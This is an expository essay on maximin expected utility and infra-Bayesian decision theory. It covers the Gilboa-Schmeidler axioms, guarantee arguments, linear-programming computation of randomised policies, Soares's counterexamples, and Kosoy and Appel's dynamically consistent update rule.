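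The rules often agree on a particular problem, so decision theorists also compare them by the general conditions they impose on an agent's preferences. In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave conditions that exactly characterise the maximin rule.

Their setting has states, lotteries and acts. A state settles everything the agent is unsure about, such as which arms would pay on the next pull. A lottery gives prizes with known probabilities. An act assigns a lottery to every state, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to all of them, so its value doesn't depend on anything unknown. An even mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a half chance of the first act's lottery and a half chance of the second's. There are six axioms:

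- *Weak order.* The agent can compare any two acts, and if it finds f at least as good as g and g at least as good as h, it finds f at least as good as h.
- *Certainty-independence.* The agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers f mixed with a constant act to g mixed with the same constant act in the same proportion.
- *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
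- *Monotonicity.* If f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f.
- *Non-degeneracy.* The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a credal set C such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

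min { expected u of the act under P : P ∈ C }.

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If the sixth axiom also holds, there is only one such set C. Without that axiom, the agent could be indifferent between everything, and then any set would fit.

The standard theory of expected utility has a stronger axiom, *independence*, which lets the agent mix f and g with any third act, not just a constant one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) explains what is wrong with the stronger version. Suppose there are two states, and the agent knows nothing about their probabilities. Act f pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and g pays the reverse. By symmetry, the agent is indifferent between them. Now mix each of them equally with f. Mixing f with itself changes nothing, but mixing g with f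 gives a half chance of 1 in both states, which removes the uncertainty. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures, although only the second has known odds.

Mixing with a constant act doesn't provide a hedge like this. Mixing f and g equally with a sure 0.6 gives 0.8 and 0.3 in the two states for f, and 0.3 and 0.8 for g, so the agent has no more reason to prefer one than before. In the 1986 working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler added that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than other mixtures, so they are less likely to reverse their preferences after mixing.

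Certainty-independence allows the agent to value hedging, and uncertainty aversion requires that hedging never make things worse. The best-case rule satisfies all the other axioms. But when every probability is allowed, it assigns f and g a value of 1 each and their even mixture a value of only 1/2, so it violates uncertainty aversion. The Hurwicz rule can violate this axiom too.

The minimum comes from the shape of the function that assigns each act its value. Certainty-independence amounts to ordinary independence on constant acts, so a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the utility function. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act, whose utility can serve as the act's value. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same utility in every state raises the value by that amount, and that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number multiplies the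 value by that number. Uncertainty aversion then implies that an even mixture of two acts has at least the average of their values. The graph of this value function therefore curves like a dome, and at every point a flat surface touches it from above. Each flat surface gives the expected utility under one probability distribution. An act's value is the height of the lowest surface at the act's point on the graph, which is the act's lowest expected utility over the set of these distributions.

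### What the axioms leave open

A Bayesian with a single prior satisfies all six axioms, because a set with one member is a credal set, so the theorem is not an argument against having a single prior. It also does little to answer someone who doubts that the worst case deserves so much attention, because the uncertainty aversion axiom already assumes much of what they would dispute.

The theorem also doesn't connect the set to evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive C from the agent's preferences, and Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues point out in *Attitude toward imprecise information* (2008) that what the agent knows isn't part of the model. So someone betting on an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls doesn't have to use the widest possible set, which would produce the severity that Ellsberg objected to. Hill notes that a person whose preferences fit a set from 0.4 to 0.6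 for the chance of black also follows the maximin rule.

But her set may be narrower because she believes the urn is roughly balanced, or because she minds uncertainty less than other people do. We can't tell which from her choices. If two people have the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when her set contains the other's. Hill concludes that the set mixes belief with taste, which is awkward for public decisions in which experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values.

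Gajdos and colleagues separate the two by making the information part of the model. The agent compares pairs, each made up of an act and a set P of distributions known to contain the true one. Their basic axioms imply that the agent applies the maximin rule to some set selected from P. Further axioms imply that the selected set is P shrunk towards its centre. The agent then ranks pairs by Ellsberg's compromise score, with the centre as the best estimate.

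The weight ε that this score puts on the lowest expected utility measures the agent's aversion to imprecise information. For the urn of unknown proportion, the centre is 1/2, and ε = 0.2 gives a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent that applies the maximin rule to every probability its evidence allows has ε = 1, which is the most cautious value but is not required by any theorem.

Each of the main axioms also has critics. Bewley saw no good argument that an agent must be able to compare every pair of options when it doesn't know the probabilities. Certainty-independence implies that a choice between two bets can't depend on the size of the stakes, since mixing both bets with a large chance of nothing only scales down the stakes. Yet someone might reasonably act on a hunch with a dollar at stake but not with her house at stake. Hill proposed a rule for such people, in which the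 set of distributions grows with the stakes.

Evidence on people's choices also counts against uncertainty aversion as a universal rule. Hill reports that when an urn could contain ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn to betting on one with equal numbers of each colour. If they prefer it whichever colour they bet on, the maximin rule cannot explain this with any set of probability distributions, because each colour's lowest probability would have to exceed 1/10, and the ten probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1. The Hurwicz rule can explain it. If every mix of colours is possible, a bet on the unknown urn scores 1 − α, so anyone with α between 0.5 and 0.9 prefers the known urn with two colours and the unknown urn with ten.

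Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that their axioms bind everyone either. They regard it as an empirical question which axioms people find convincing. They call a preference objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. Objectively rational preferences may leave some options unranked, but the agent still has to choose between them.

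Under their axioms, the objective preferences follow the unanimity rule and the final choices follow the maximin rule, and both rules use the same set of probability distributions. Two conditions connect the preferences to the choices. *Consistency* means that the agent's final choices respect every objective preference. *Caution* means that if an uncertain option isn't objectively at least as good as a certain one, the agent treats the certain one as at least as good when making its final choice.

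The slot machines show how these conditions lead to the minimum. In its worst environment, arm 2 pays only 0.4 on average, which is worse than a sure payment of 0.45 a pull, so by Caution the agent finds the sure payment at least as good as arm 2. The same holds for any sure payment above 0.4. If the sure payment is 0.4 or less, arm 2 is at least as good in every environment, so by Consistency the agent finds arm 2 at least as good. Arm 2 is therefore worth exactly 0.4 to the agent. Arm 1 is worth 0.3 by the same reasoning, so the agent prefers arm 2, whereas the unanimity rule left the two arms unranked.

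Consistency is hard to reject, but Caution is a strong demand, as Gilboa and colleagues admit. Without it, a maximin agent could use any smaller credal set inside the original one, including a single prior. Bewley's agent also needs a default when its evidence doesn't settle a choice, but it uses the status quo instead of certainty, and the evidence doesn't favour either default.

### The argument from guarantees

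A designer can also defend the maximin rule without any axioms about preferences. Let π* be the policy that the rule selects from a set E, and let V be its lowest expected utility over the set. If the true environment e* belongs to E, then

EU(π*, e*) ≥ min { EU(π*, e) : e ∈ E } = V.

So the agent gets at least V on average, and no other policy guarantees more over the same set. The agent doesn't need to know which environment in the set is the true one, or how likely each is.

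Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that nothing in infra-Bayesianism seems to require using the worst case. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory were adjusted to match. He doubted that risk aversion was a sufficient justification, because people's risk aversion looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning. He wondered whether the only important step was to stop averaging over the unknown part, in which case many rules might work.

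Kosoy replied that worst-case reasoning is meant to give guarantees. If an agent can learn the hypotheses on its list and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run the agent obtains at least the utility which that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning gives only an upper bound on what the agent can expect. If arm 1's range runs from 0.2 to 0.9, an agent that follows the best-case rule plays arm 1 because of the 0.9 but can count on only 0.2. Kosoy did agree that best-case reasoning, with suitably altered rewards, would recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Her reply is therefore a reason to prefer the worst case when the agent needs a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every result of the theory depends on the worst case.

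Shah accepted the point about guarantees but asked what in reality determines the credal set, since a set that can represent any degree of risk aversion might only rationalise what the agent already wanted to do. Kosoy answered that a credal set can be read as a claim that the true distribution is one of its members. A designer who reads it this way starts with a claim about the world and derives the choice from it, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from choices.

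Wanting a guarantee is still not enough reason to choose the maximin rule, because the minimax regret rule gives one too. In the slot-machine problem, the maximin rule guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a pull, and the minimax regret rule guarantees an average within 0.1875 of the better arm's. An agent that will run out of money if it averages less than 0.4 needs the maximin guarantee, but an agent whose owner will compare it with a competitor may care more about the regret guarantee.

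Kosoy's answer to this is that minimax regret reduces to the maximin rule if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. Let V*(e) be the expected utility of the best policy for environment e. The regret of π in e is V*(e) − EU(π, e), so making the largest regret as small as possible is the same as maximising

min { EU(π, e) − V*(e) : e ∈ E }.

This is the maximin rule with a constant subtracted in each environment. Kosoy has also described an unpublished theorem about a designer who lists requirements on a policy from weakest to strongest and wants the agent to meet the strongest it can. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions, some infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes the maximin rule select exactly the policies that do this. If the theorem holds, the rule can express almost any guarantee, but the designer still has to choose the guarantee.

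## Computing the choice and checking what it guarantees

A designer who wants the maximin guarantee has to find the policy that provides it. If there are finitely many policies and environments, the designer can calculate it from a table, and the answer may be a policy that uses a random draw. We can then run the same calculation on two examples that Soares devised to show that the rule leads to bad choices.

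### From a table to a policy

The agent can compute its choice from a table with policies as rows, environments as columns, and the expected utility EU(π, e) in each cell. The lowest number in a row is the expected utility that policy guarantees. If the agent can't randomise, it picks the policy whose lowest number is highest.

Tables like this are as old as decision theory. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, reconstruct one from Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for living as a believer. The rows are a pious life and a worldly one, and the columns are God's existence and non-existence. They regard Pascal's distinction between what a person chooses and what she can't influence as a breakthrough.

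A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but the table only needs a column for each corner of the set, meaning each member that isn't a mixture of others. In an example from Gilboa and Marinacci, John, a 70-year-old smoker, looks up his risk of heart disease on five online calculators and gets answers from 25% to 53%. If his credal set contains every probability in that range, two columns are enough, because the expected utility of any policy is linear in the probability and so is lowest at one end of the range.

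Here is a small table to work through:

| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 6 | 3 |

If the agent must pick a single action, it picks b, which guarantees an expected utility of 3. It can guarantee more if it is allowed to randomise. If it plays a with probability q and b otherwise, its expected utility is 3 + 5q in environment 1 and 6 − 4q in environment 2. Raising q increases the first value and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at q = 1/3. The agent's expected utility is then 14/3, or about 4.67, in either environment.

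For larger tables, the agent solves a linear program. Let x(π) be the probability of using policy π, and let v be the guaranteed value. The program is to

maximise v, subject to

Σ x(π) · EU(π, e) ≥ v for every environment e,

where the probabilities x(π) are at least 0 and add up to 1. Standard software can solve such programs with thousands of rows and columns.

The same method works for a prior over several sets. Each set Eᵢ has its own guaranteed value vᵢ, which only the environments in Eᵢ constrain, and the agent maximises Σ ζ(i) · vᵢ. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the set containing both environments in the table and weight 1 − w to environment 1 alone. If w is above 5/9, it still plays a with probability 1/3. If w is below 5/9, it always plays a, because environment 1 has enough weight to make up for the low value of a in environment 2.

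Tables quickly become too large when the agent acts many times. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, even a policy that ignores the agent's own past actions has to specify an action for 1,023 different sequences of observations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such policies. But there are only about a million complete histories. The agent can therefore use one variable per history, x(h), which is the product of the probabilities its policy gives to the actions in h. If P(h | e) is the product of the probabilities that the environment gives to the observations in h, the expected utility is

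Σ x(h) · P(h | e) · U(h), summed over all complete histories h.

This is still linear in the variables. The only extra constraints ensure that the probabilities of the possible next actions add up correctly after each partial history.

### The least favourable prior

Suppose an agent had a prior that gave environment 1 probability y. Action a would have expected utility 2 + 6y and action b would have 6 − 3y. The higher of the two is smallest at y = 4/9, the least favourable prior, where both equal 14/3. This is also the most that the maximin agent can guarantee by randomising.

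The two values are equal in every finite table by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Half of the proof is to show that no guarantee can exceed the best expected utility under the least favourable prior. An average over environments can't be lower than the lowest value, so a policy that guarantees some amount has an expected utility of at least that amount under every prior, including the least favourable one.

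To see why the guarantee reaches that limit, plot each policy as a point, with its expected utility in environment 1 on the horizontal axis and its expected utility in environment 2 on the vertical axis. Action a is at (8, 2), action b is at (3, 6), and randomising gives every point on the line between them. The best guarantee is at (14/3, 14/3), and no available point is higher on both axes. So the available points don't overlap with the region above and to the right of (14/3, 14/3). Both regions are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Here the line is

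4 × (utility in environment 1) + 5 × (utility in environment 2) = 42.

Dividing by 9 gives weights of 4/9 and 5/9 and a total of 14/3. These weights are the least favourable prior, under which no policy is worth more than 14/3. The weights can't be negative, because the region on the far side of the line extends without limit upwards and to the right. With more environments, the same argument works with a flat surface in place of the line.

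The theorem gives a simple way to check a computer's answer. We can use the policy's probabilities to calculate its expected utility in each environment and confirm that it guarantees 14/3, then use the prior's probabilities to confirm that no policy guarantees more.

The prior can't replace the policy, because a Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between a, b and every mixture of them. She might play a outright and get only 2 in environment 2. The prior also doesn't represent the maximin agent's belief. If the value of a in environment 1 rose from 8 to 12, the least favourable probability of environment 1 would fall from 4/9 to 4/13, even though the agent had learned nothing about which environment was real.

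Still, an observer couldn't tell a maximin agent that randomises from a Bayesian by watching a single choice. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, cite a general version of this result, which Kuzmics had derived from a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. If a person can randomise and stick to the outcome, any choice that the standard models of ambiguity aversion allow is one that a Bayesian with some prior could also make.

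### When the environment can respond to the draw

The guarantee of 14/3 assumes that the environment doesn't depend on the result of the draw. Suppose instead that an opponent sees the result before choosing the environment. The agent then gets 2 whenever it draws a and 3 whenever it draws b. With q = 1/3, it averages 8/3, which is less than the 3 it would get by always playing b. Against such an opponent, a randomised policy earns a weighted average of its actions' lowest values, which can't exceed the highest of those values.

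We can represent this opponent by adding a column to the table. The new environment behaves like environment 2 if the agent plays a and like environment 1 if it plays b, so a is worth 2 in it and b is worth 3. Neither action's lowest value changes. But a randomised policy is worth only 3 − q in the new column, so the linear program's solution is now to play b every time.

An agent that never randomises can leave this column out, for the same reason it can leave out an environment that copies its action. An agent that uses a coin should include the column in its set if something could see the coin, or read its random number generator, before responding. It can leave the column out if the relevant facts were settled before the toss, as long as nobody who settled them could predict the result.

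Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, proposes a formula for cases in between. The agent puts a weight δ, between 0 and 1, on the possibility that randomising removes the uncertainty. The score of a randomised choice is

δ × (lowest expected utility of the mixture) + (1 − δ) × (average of the options' own lowest expected utilities).

In the table with two environments, a mixture with q no higher than 1/3 scores 3 + q(6δ − 1). The agent should therefore randomise only if δ is above 1/6, and then use q = 1/3. Saito treats δ as a subjective belief and considers either extreme legitimate. A designer can often do better by investigating whether anything in the world can respond to a draw.

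### The Game of Drawers

Soares tested the maximin rule with a game he describes in *Knightian uncertainty*. A player faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and has no probabilities for them. Each box has two drawers, A and B, and the player has to choose one.

| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 (average $3) | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 (average $5) | $3 |
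| B | Win $2 | Win $10 | $2 |

If utility is measured in dollars, a maximin player chooses drawer A and loses $1,000 with probability 99%. Randomising doesn't change this, because every mixture has its lowest expected utility in Box 1, where A is better than B. Soares expects most people to choose drawer B, and concludes that the rule doesn't provide the caution that makes it appealing.

Soares has a point, because the maximin guarantee applies only to averages. A player who chooses drawer A in 100 separate games still has a 37% chance of losing all of them, which would cost her $100,000.

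But the choice of drawer A depends on treating money as utility. Let u be the utility of winning $99,300, with the smaller amounts kept at face value. In Box 1, drawer A is worth 0.01u − 990 and drawer B is worth 2. Drawer A is better only if u is above 99,200, so the player switches to drawer B if she values the $99,300 at even 0.2% less than its face value.

Real people discount large prizes by much more than that. Suppose a player has $10,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so each doubling is equally good for her. In either box, drawer A is then about as bad for her as losing $772 for certain, so she chooses drawer B under the maximin rule, as she would under any prior. Drawer A in Box 1 would be better for her than a sure $2 only if she had more than about $50 million, because losing $1,000 would then barely reduce her utility.

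Soares makes the same point about money when he defends expected utility maximisation. He imagines choosing between a sure $100 and rolling a thousand-sided die, which costs him $898 if it lands on 1 and otherwise pays $101. The die pays a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would take the sure $100. If the amounts were utilities instead of dollars, he would roll the die without hesitation, because the utilities would already include everything he disliked about losing. He concludes that caution belongs in the utilities and needs no special decision rule.

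A maximin agent can also build caution into its utilities. If the amounts in the Game of Drawers really are utilities, a Bayesian who knew she was facing Box 1 would choose drawer A too, and she would have no grounds for calling the gamble reckless.

Soares still has a good objection. Drawer A is better than drawer B by 1 in Box 1 and worse by 5 in Box 2, but the maximin player gives no weight to the loss in Box 2. A Bayesian would choose drawer A only if she thought the probability of Box 1 was above 5/6. If the boxes turn up equally often, drawer A earns an average of 4 a game and drawer B earns 6, so the maximin player couldn't blame bad luck if Soares asked why she isn't rich.

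She can avoid the loss if she knows anything useful about the boxes. If she is confident that the probability of Box 1 is below 5/6, she can restrict her set accordingly, and the maximin rule then selects drawer B. If she knows nothing about the boxes, she can't know that drawer B will earn more, but she also has no reason to expect Box 1.

### A bet at a billion to one

In Soares's other example, a tennis match is already over. The bettor knows that one player was much stronger but doesn't know which. A friend she trusts has given her a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player called Anabel won, but she hasn't worked out whether it is true. She therefore thinks her credence that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, without knowing which. A bookmaker offers her odds of a billion to one on whichever player she likes. According to Soares, she has to refuse if she follows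 the maximin rule.

The table shows her options for a stake of 1, again in units of utility.

| Choice | Anabel won | Anabel lost | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on Anabel | 1,000,000,000 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet on her opponent | −1 | 1,000,000,000 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Declining is the best of these three rows. But the bettor can also toss a fair coin to choose which player to back. Whoever won the match, she has an even chance of having backed the winner, so her expected gain is 499,999,999.5. This is the solution to the linear program, and it makes the bet extremely attractive. At odds of k to 1, the coin toss guarantees an expected gain of (k − 1)/2, so she accepts any odds better than even, as would a Bayesian who gave each player a probability of 1/2.

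The coin does the same job as splitting the stake. If the bookmaker let her bet half a unit on each player, she would gain 499,999,999.5 for certain. The connection also holds when the two players have different odds, say k₁ to 1 and k₂ to 1. The best random draw then guarantees

(k₁k₂ − 1)/(k₁ + k₂ + 2).

This is positive exactly when k₁k₂ is above 1, which is also when someone who could bet on both players could guarantee a profit. For example, at odds of 3 to 1 on Anabel and 1 to 2 on her opponent, the bettor should back Anabel with probability 3/11, which gives an expected gain of 1/11 whoever wins.

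### Raiffa's argument and its limits

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used a coin in this way in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's urns. Ellsberg (2001) recounts the argument in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his 1962 doctoral dissertation. Someone has drawn a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion but hasn't revealed its colour. A chooser who can bet on either colour tosses a coin and bets on red if it lands heads and black if tails. Whichever colour the ball is, she has an even chance of winning. So a free choice of colour should be worth at least as much to her as a bet on red from an urn that she knows is half red.

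Raiffa tried this on his students. Most initially offered much more to bet on the known urn, for example $35 compared with $5. After he pointed out the coin toss, they eventually offered the same for both.

Ellsberg accepted the calculation and showed that his own compromise rule agrees with it. He set the utility of $100 at 10, took equal numbers of each colour as the best estimate, and let the chance of red range from 1/4 to 3/4. With half the weight on the best estimate, a bet on red scores 3.75, but the coin toss scores 5 because its odds of winning don't depend on the urn. The forum post *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* also shows that randomising can be strictly better. If an event's probability is between 2/5 and 3/5, a bet for or against it guarantees only a 2/5 chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between the two bets guarantees a 1/2 chance.

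However, Ellsberg's questions had never let anyone choose both the urn and the colour. If the only bet available on the unknown urn is on red, the chooser cannot toss a coin to pick the colour. Ellsberg predicted that Raiffa's students would go back to offering about $5 for such a bet, which Raiffa had not asked them about.

Because of this limit, part of Soares's objection still holds. If the bookmaker offers odds only on Anabel, taking the bet with any probability above 0 makes the lowest expected utility negative. A maximin bettor whose set includes every probability from 0 to 1 therefore declines the bet, even at odds of a billion to one.

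Declining can be sensible if the bookmaker knows who won. One of Soares's readers compared this to someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and then invites bets. A bettor can reasonably think that heads has a probability of 1/2 and still refuse to let the person who tossed the coin choose which side to bet against. But if the offer reveals nothing about the match, refusing odds of a billion to one seems absurd.

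The bettor declines because her set of probabilities is so wide. She declines only if it includes probabilities of about one in a billion or less that Anabel won, and not having worked out whether a logical sentence is true is hardly evidence for such a tiny probability. She could instead hold two hypotheses, one that gives Anabel an even chance and one that allows every probability. If the first has a weight of just one in a million, the bet is worth about 499 to her. She would still have to defend that weight against Soares's complaint that the division between prior and set is arbitrary.

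The ability to randomise also protects an agent from exploitation. In *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), a principal writes a contract and an agent acts under it. The principal can exploit the agent's aversion to ambiguity only if the agent cannot randomise between actions.

### Sticking to the result

A coin toss provides its guarantee only if the agent obeys the result. Suppose the tennis bettor tosses a coin and the result is to back Anabel. If she now judges that bet on its own, its lowest value is −1, and she would rather decline. Similarly, an agent that draws action a from the earlier table could switch to b after noticing that the lowest value is 2 for a and 3 for b. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that someone who reconsiders in this way may keep tossing the coin and finally bet on the known urn. *Ambiguous Contracts* mentions a condition proposed by the economist Sophie Bade, under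 which agents don't change their beliefs in response to signals unrelated to the environment, such as an independent coin toss.

Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment on whether people find the coin toss convincing. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. Each participant made a single bet. A bet on white wins with probability 49%, while tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins with probability 50% whatever the second urn contains. Some participants could also choose to have a third party toss a fair coin and the experimenters place the bet it selected. The others could only imagine a coin and follow it themselves.

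Some participants also watched two short videos before choosing, neither of which recommended a bet. One video explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning, whichever colour comes out of the urn. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again.

| Share betting on white | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined coin only | 45% | 58% |
| Offer of a real coin, tossed by a third party | 37% | 23% |

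After both videos, participants were much less likely to bet on white if they were offered a real coin toss, which 55% of them accepted. The gap between 58% and 23% is too large to be plausibly due to chance, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% is less reliable because each group had only about 60 people.

The 23% who bet on white despite the offer chose an option with a lower chance of winning no matter what the urn contained, so the maximin rule can't explain their choice. But the results for many of the others fit the idea that a coin toss is a good hedge only when something holds them to its outcome. Kuzmics and colleagues suggest that such people would want an outside device to randomise for them, because they can't make a random choice and commit to it on their own.

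## Updating on observations without abandoning the plan

Someone who tosses a coin to choose her bet may drop the plan once she sees how the coin landed. A maximin agent may do the same when it learns something about its environment. If it recalculates its best action after each observation instead of following the policy it chose at the start, it may lose the guarantee that the policy provided. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, after an observation, it makes the choice its original plan prescribed. Kosoy and Appel found no good way to achieve this by updating a set of environments, so they attached extra information to each member of the set.

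### A coin and two environments

Two environments illustrate the problem. In both, the agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. In COPY, it gets 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent's set of possible environments contains both, with no weights on them.

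| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent should do that. If it can't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" after heads as well.

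Suppose the coin lands heads. The obvious way to update is to condition each environment separately on this observation and then apply the maximin rule. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so both remain in the set. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest value is 0 for both answers, so the agent has no reason to prefer "tails", even though its plan required that answer.

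Randomising makes the loss easier to measure. Suppose the agent says "tails" after tails, says "heads" after heads with probability q, and knows that nothing in its environment can respond to its random draw. Before the coin lands, this plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5q in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5q in REVERSE HEADS. The two are equal at q = 1/4, where the plan guarantees 0.625. If the agent instead updates each environment separately after seeing heads, it compares q in COPY with 1 − q in REVERSE HEADS and chooses q = 1/2. Judged before the coin lands, that choice guarantees only 0.5, the same as always saying "tails".

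The plan favours "tails" after heads because the agent earns 1 after tails in COPY but only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, and it makes up the difference by doing better after heads in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent updates separately once the coin has landed heads, it no longer counts that difference and so stops compensating for it.

### Why probabilities alone are not enough

Updating each environment separately also ignores how probable the observation was in each one. Suppose a warning light comes on with probability 0.5 in environment A and 0.01 in environment B. If the light stays off, the agent gets 1. If it comes on, the agent must press one of two buttons.

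| Button | Reward in A | Reward in B | Whole plan in A | Whole plan in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.992 |
| Red | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.998 |

The best plan is to press green, which guarantees 0.95. Randomising can't improve on this, because A is the worse environment for any mixture of the buttons. But if the light comes on and the agent updates each environment separately, the lowest reward is 0.2 for green and 0.3 for red, so red looks better. The agent takes B as seriously as A, even though the light was 50 times as likely in A.

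Multiplying each reward by the probability of the light in its environment does not fix the problem. Green is then worth 0.45 in A and 0.002 in B, and red is worth 0.15 in A and 0.008 in B. Red still has the higher minimum, and B is now the worse environment for every mixture of the two as well. The scaling was meant to reduce B's influence, but it makes B's values so small that they are always the minimum, so B alone determines the choice.

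B's numbers are small because nearly all the expected utility in B comes from histories in which the light stays off. Those histories contribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in A and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in B. Adding these amounts back gives the whole-plan values in the table, and green is again the better choice.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each probability distribution with an *affine measure*, which is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor, and b is a constant. The affine measure assigns a policy the value

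λ × (expected utility under μ) + b.

The agent starts with λ = 1 and b = 0 for every distribution in its set. With utilities between 0 and 1, it updates on an observation in three steps:

1. It removes the histories that the observation rules out, without scaling up the rest. The new λ is the old one multiplied by the probability that μ gave to the observation.
2. It adds to b the expected utility that the removed histories would have contributed under its plan.
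3. It renormalises the whole set, by subtracting one number from every constant and then dividing every λ and b by another. It chooses the two numbers so that a utility of 0 in every remaining history has a lowest value of 0, and a utility of 1 in every remaining history has a lowest value of 1.

This is what happens in the coin example after heads, if the agent planned to say "tails" after tails:

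| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|
| Scale λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of saying "heads" with probability q | 0.5q + 0.5 | 0.5(1 − q) + 0.25 |
| The same value after renormalising | q + 0.5 | 1 − q |

To renormalise, the agent subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. The two values are equal at q = 1/4, as in the original plan. An agent that can't randomise says "tails", because the lowest value is 0.5 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

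The update always preserves the plan. A policy's expected utility in an environment is the part that comes from histories consistent with the observation plus the part that comes from all other histories. The scaled distribution gives the first part and the constant gives the second, so before renormalising, each affine measure assigns a policy the same expected utility it had at the start. Renormalising subtracts the same number from all these values and divides them by the same positive number, so it can't change which policy has the highest minimum.

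The agent can repeat this update as more observations arrive. If its plan for the excluded histories stays fixed, updating on one observation and then another gives the same set as updating on both at once. The computation is also manageable in small problems. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update is linear before renormalising, so it creates no new corners. Their program therefore stores and updates only the corners of the set.

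### Bayes' rule as a special case

The renormalised value of any way of continuing after the observation is

(V − V₀) / (V₁ − V₀).

V is the lowest expected utility of the whole policy with that continuation. V₀ is what V would be if every history consistent with the observation had utility 0, and V₁ is what it would be if they all had utility 1. In the coin example, V₀ is 0.25 and V₁ is 0.75.

Suppose the set contains a single distribution that gives the observation probability P. Let b be the expected utility from the excluded histories and c the expected utility of the continuation given the observation. Then V is b + Pc, V₀ is b and V₁ is b + P, so the formula reduces to c, the ordinary conditional expected utility given by Bayes' rule. Because b cancels, a Bayesian can ignore histories that didn't happen. With two or more distributions, b can differ between them, and subtracting the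 same number from each doesn't remove the differences.

For a single distribution, the denominator V₁ − V₀ is the probability of the observation. For a larger set, it measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens after the observation. If it is 0, the update is undefined, just as a Bayesian can't condition on an event of probability 0.

When an agent has a prior over several sets, it uses the same quantity, V₁ − V₀, in place of the likelihood. It updates each set, multiplies the set's prior weight by the set's V₁ − V₀, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose it gives weight 1/2 to the set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and weight 1/2 to a single environment in which the coin lands heads 90% of the time. After heads, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9, so they become 5/14 and 9/14. A set gets weight 0 if the agent's actions and the remaining events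 can no longer affect its guarantee.

### What the update depends on

Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian can't update her beliefs before deciding what she wants, because the constants are amounts of utility. Suppose REVERSE HEADS paid r after tails instead of 0.5. The optimal probability q of saying "heads" after heads would then be r/2. If r were 1, the constants would be equal and the agent would choose q = 1/2, in agreement with separate updating. So the size of a reward that the agent can no longer receive affects what it should do now. Two agents with the same set and the same observations can end up with different sets of affine measures if they have different goals.

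The constants also depend on the agent's plan for the histories that didn't occur. If the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, it should say "heads" with probability 3/4, or always if it can't randomise. This is the best continuation of a bad plan, and the agent would have chosen it beforehand if it had known it would make that mistake after tails.

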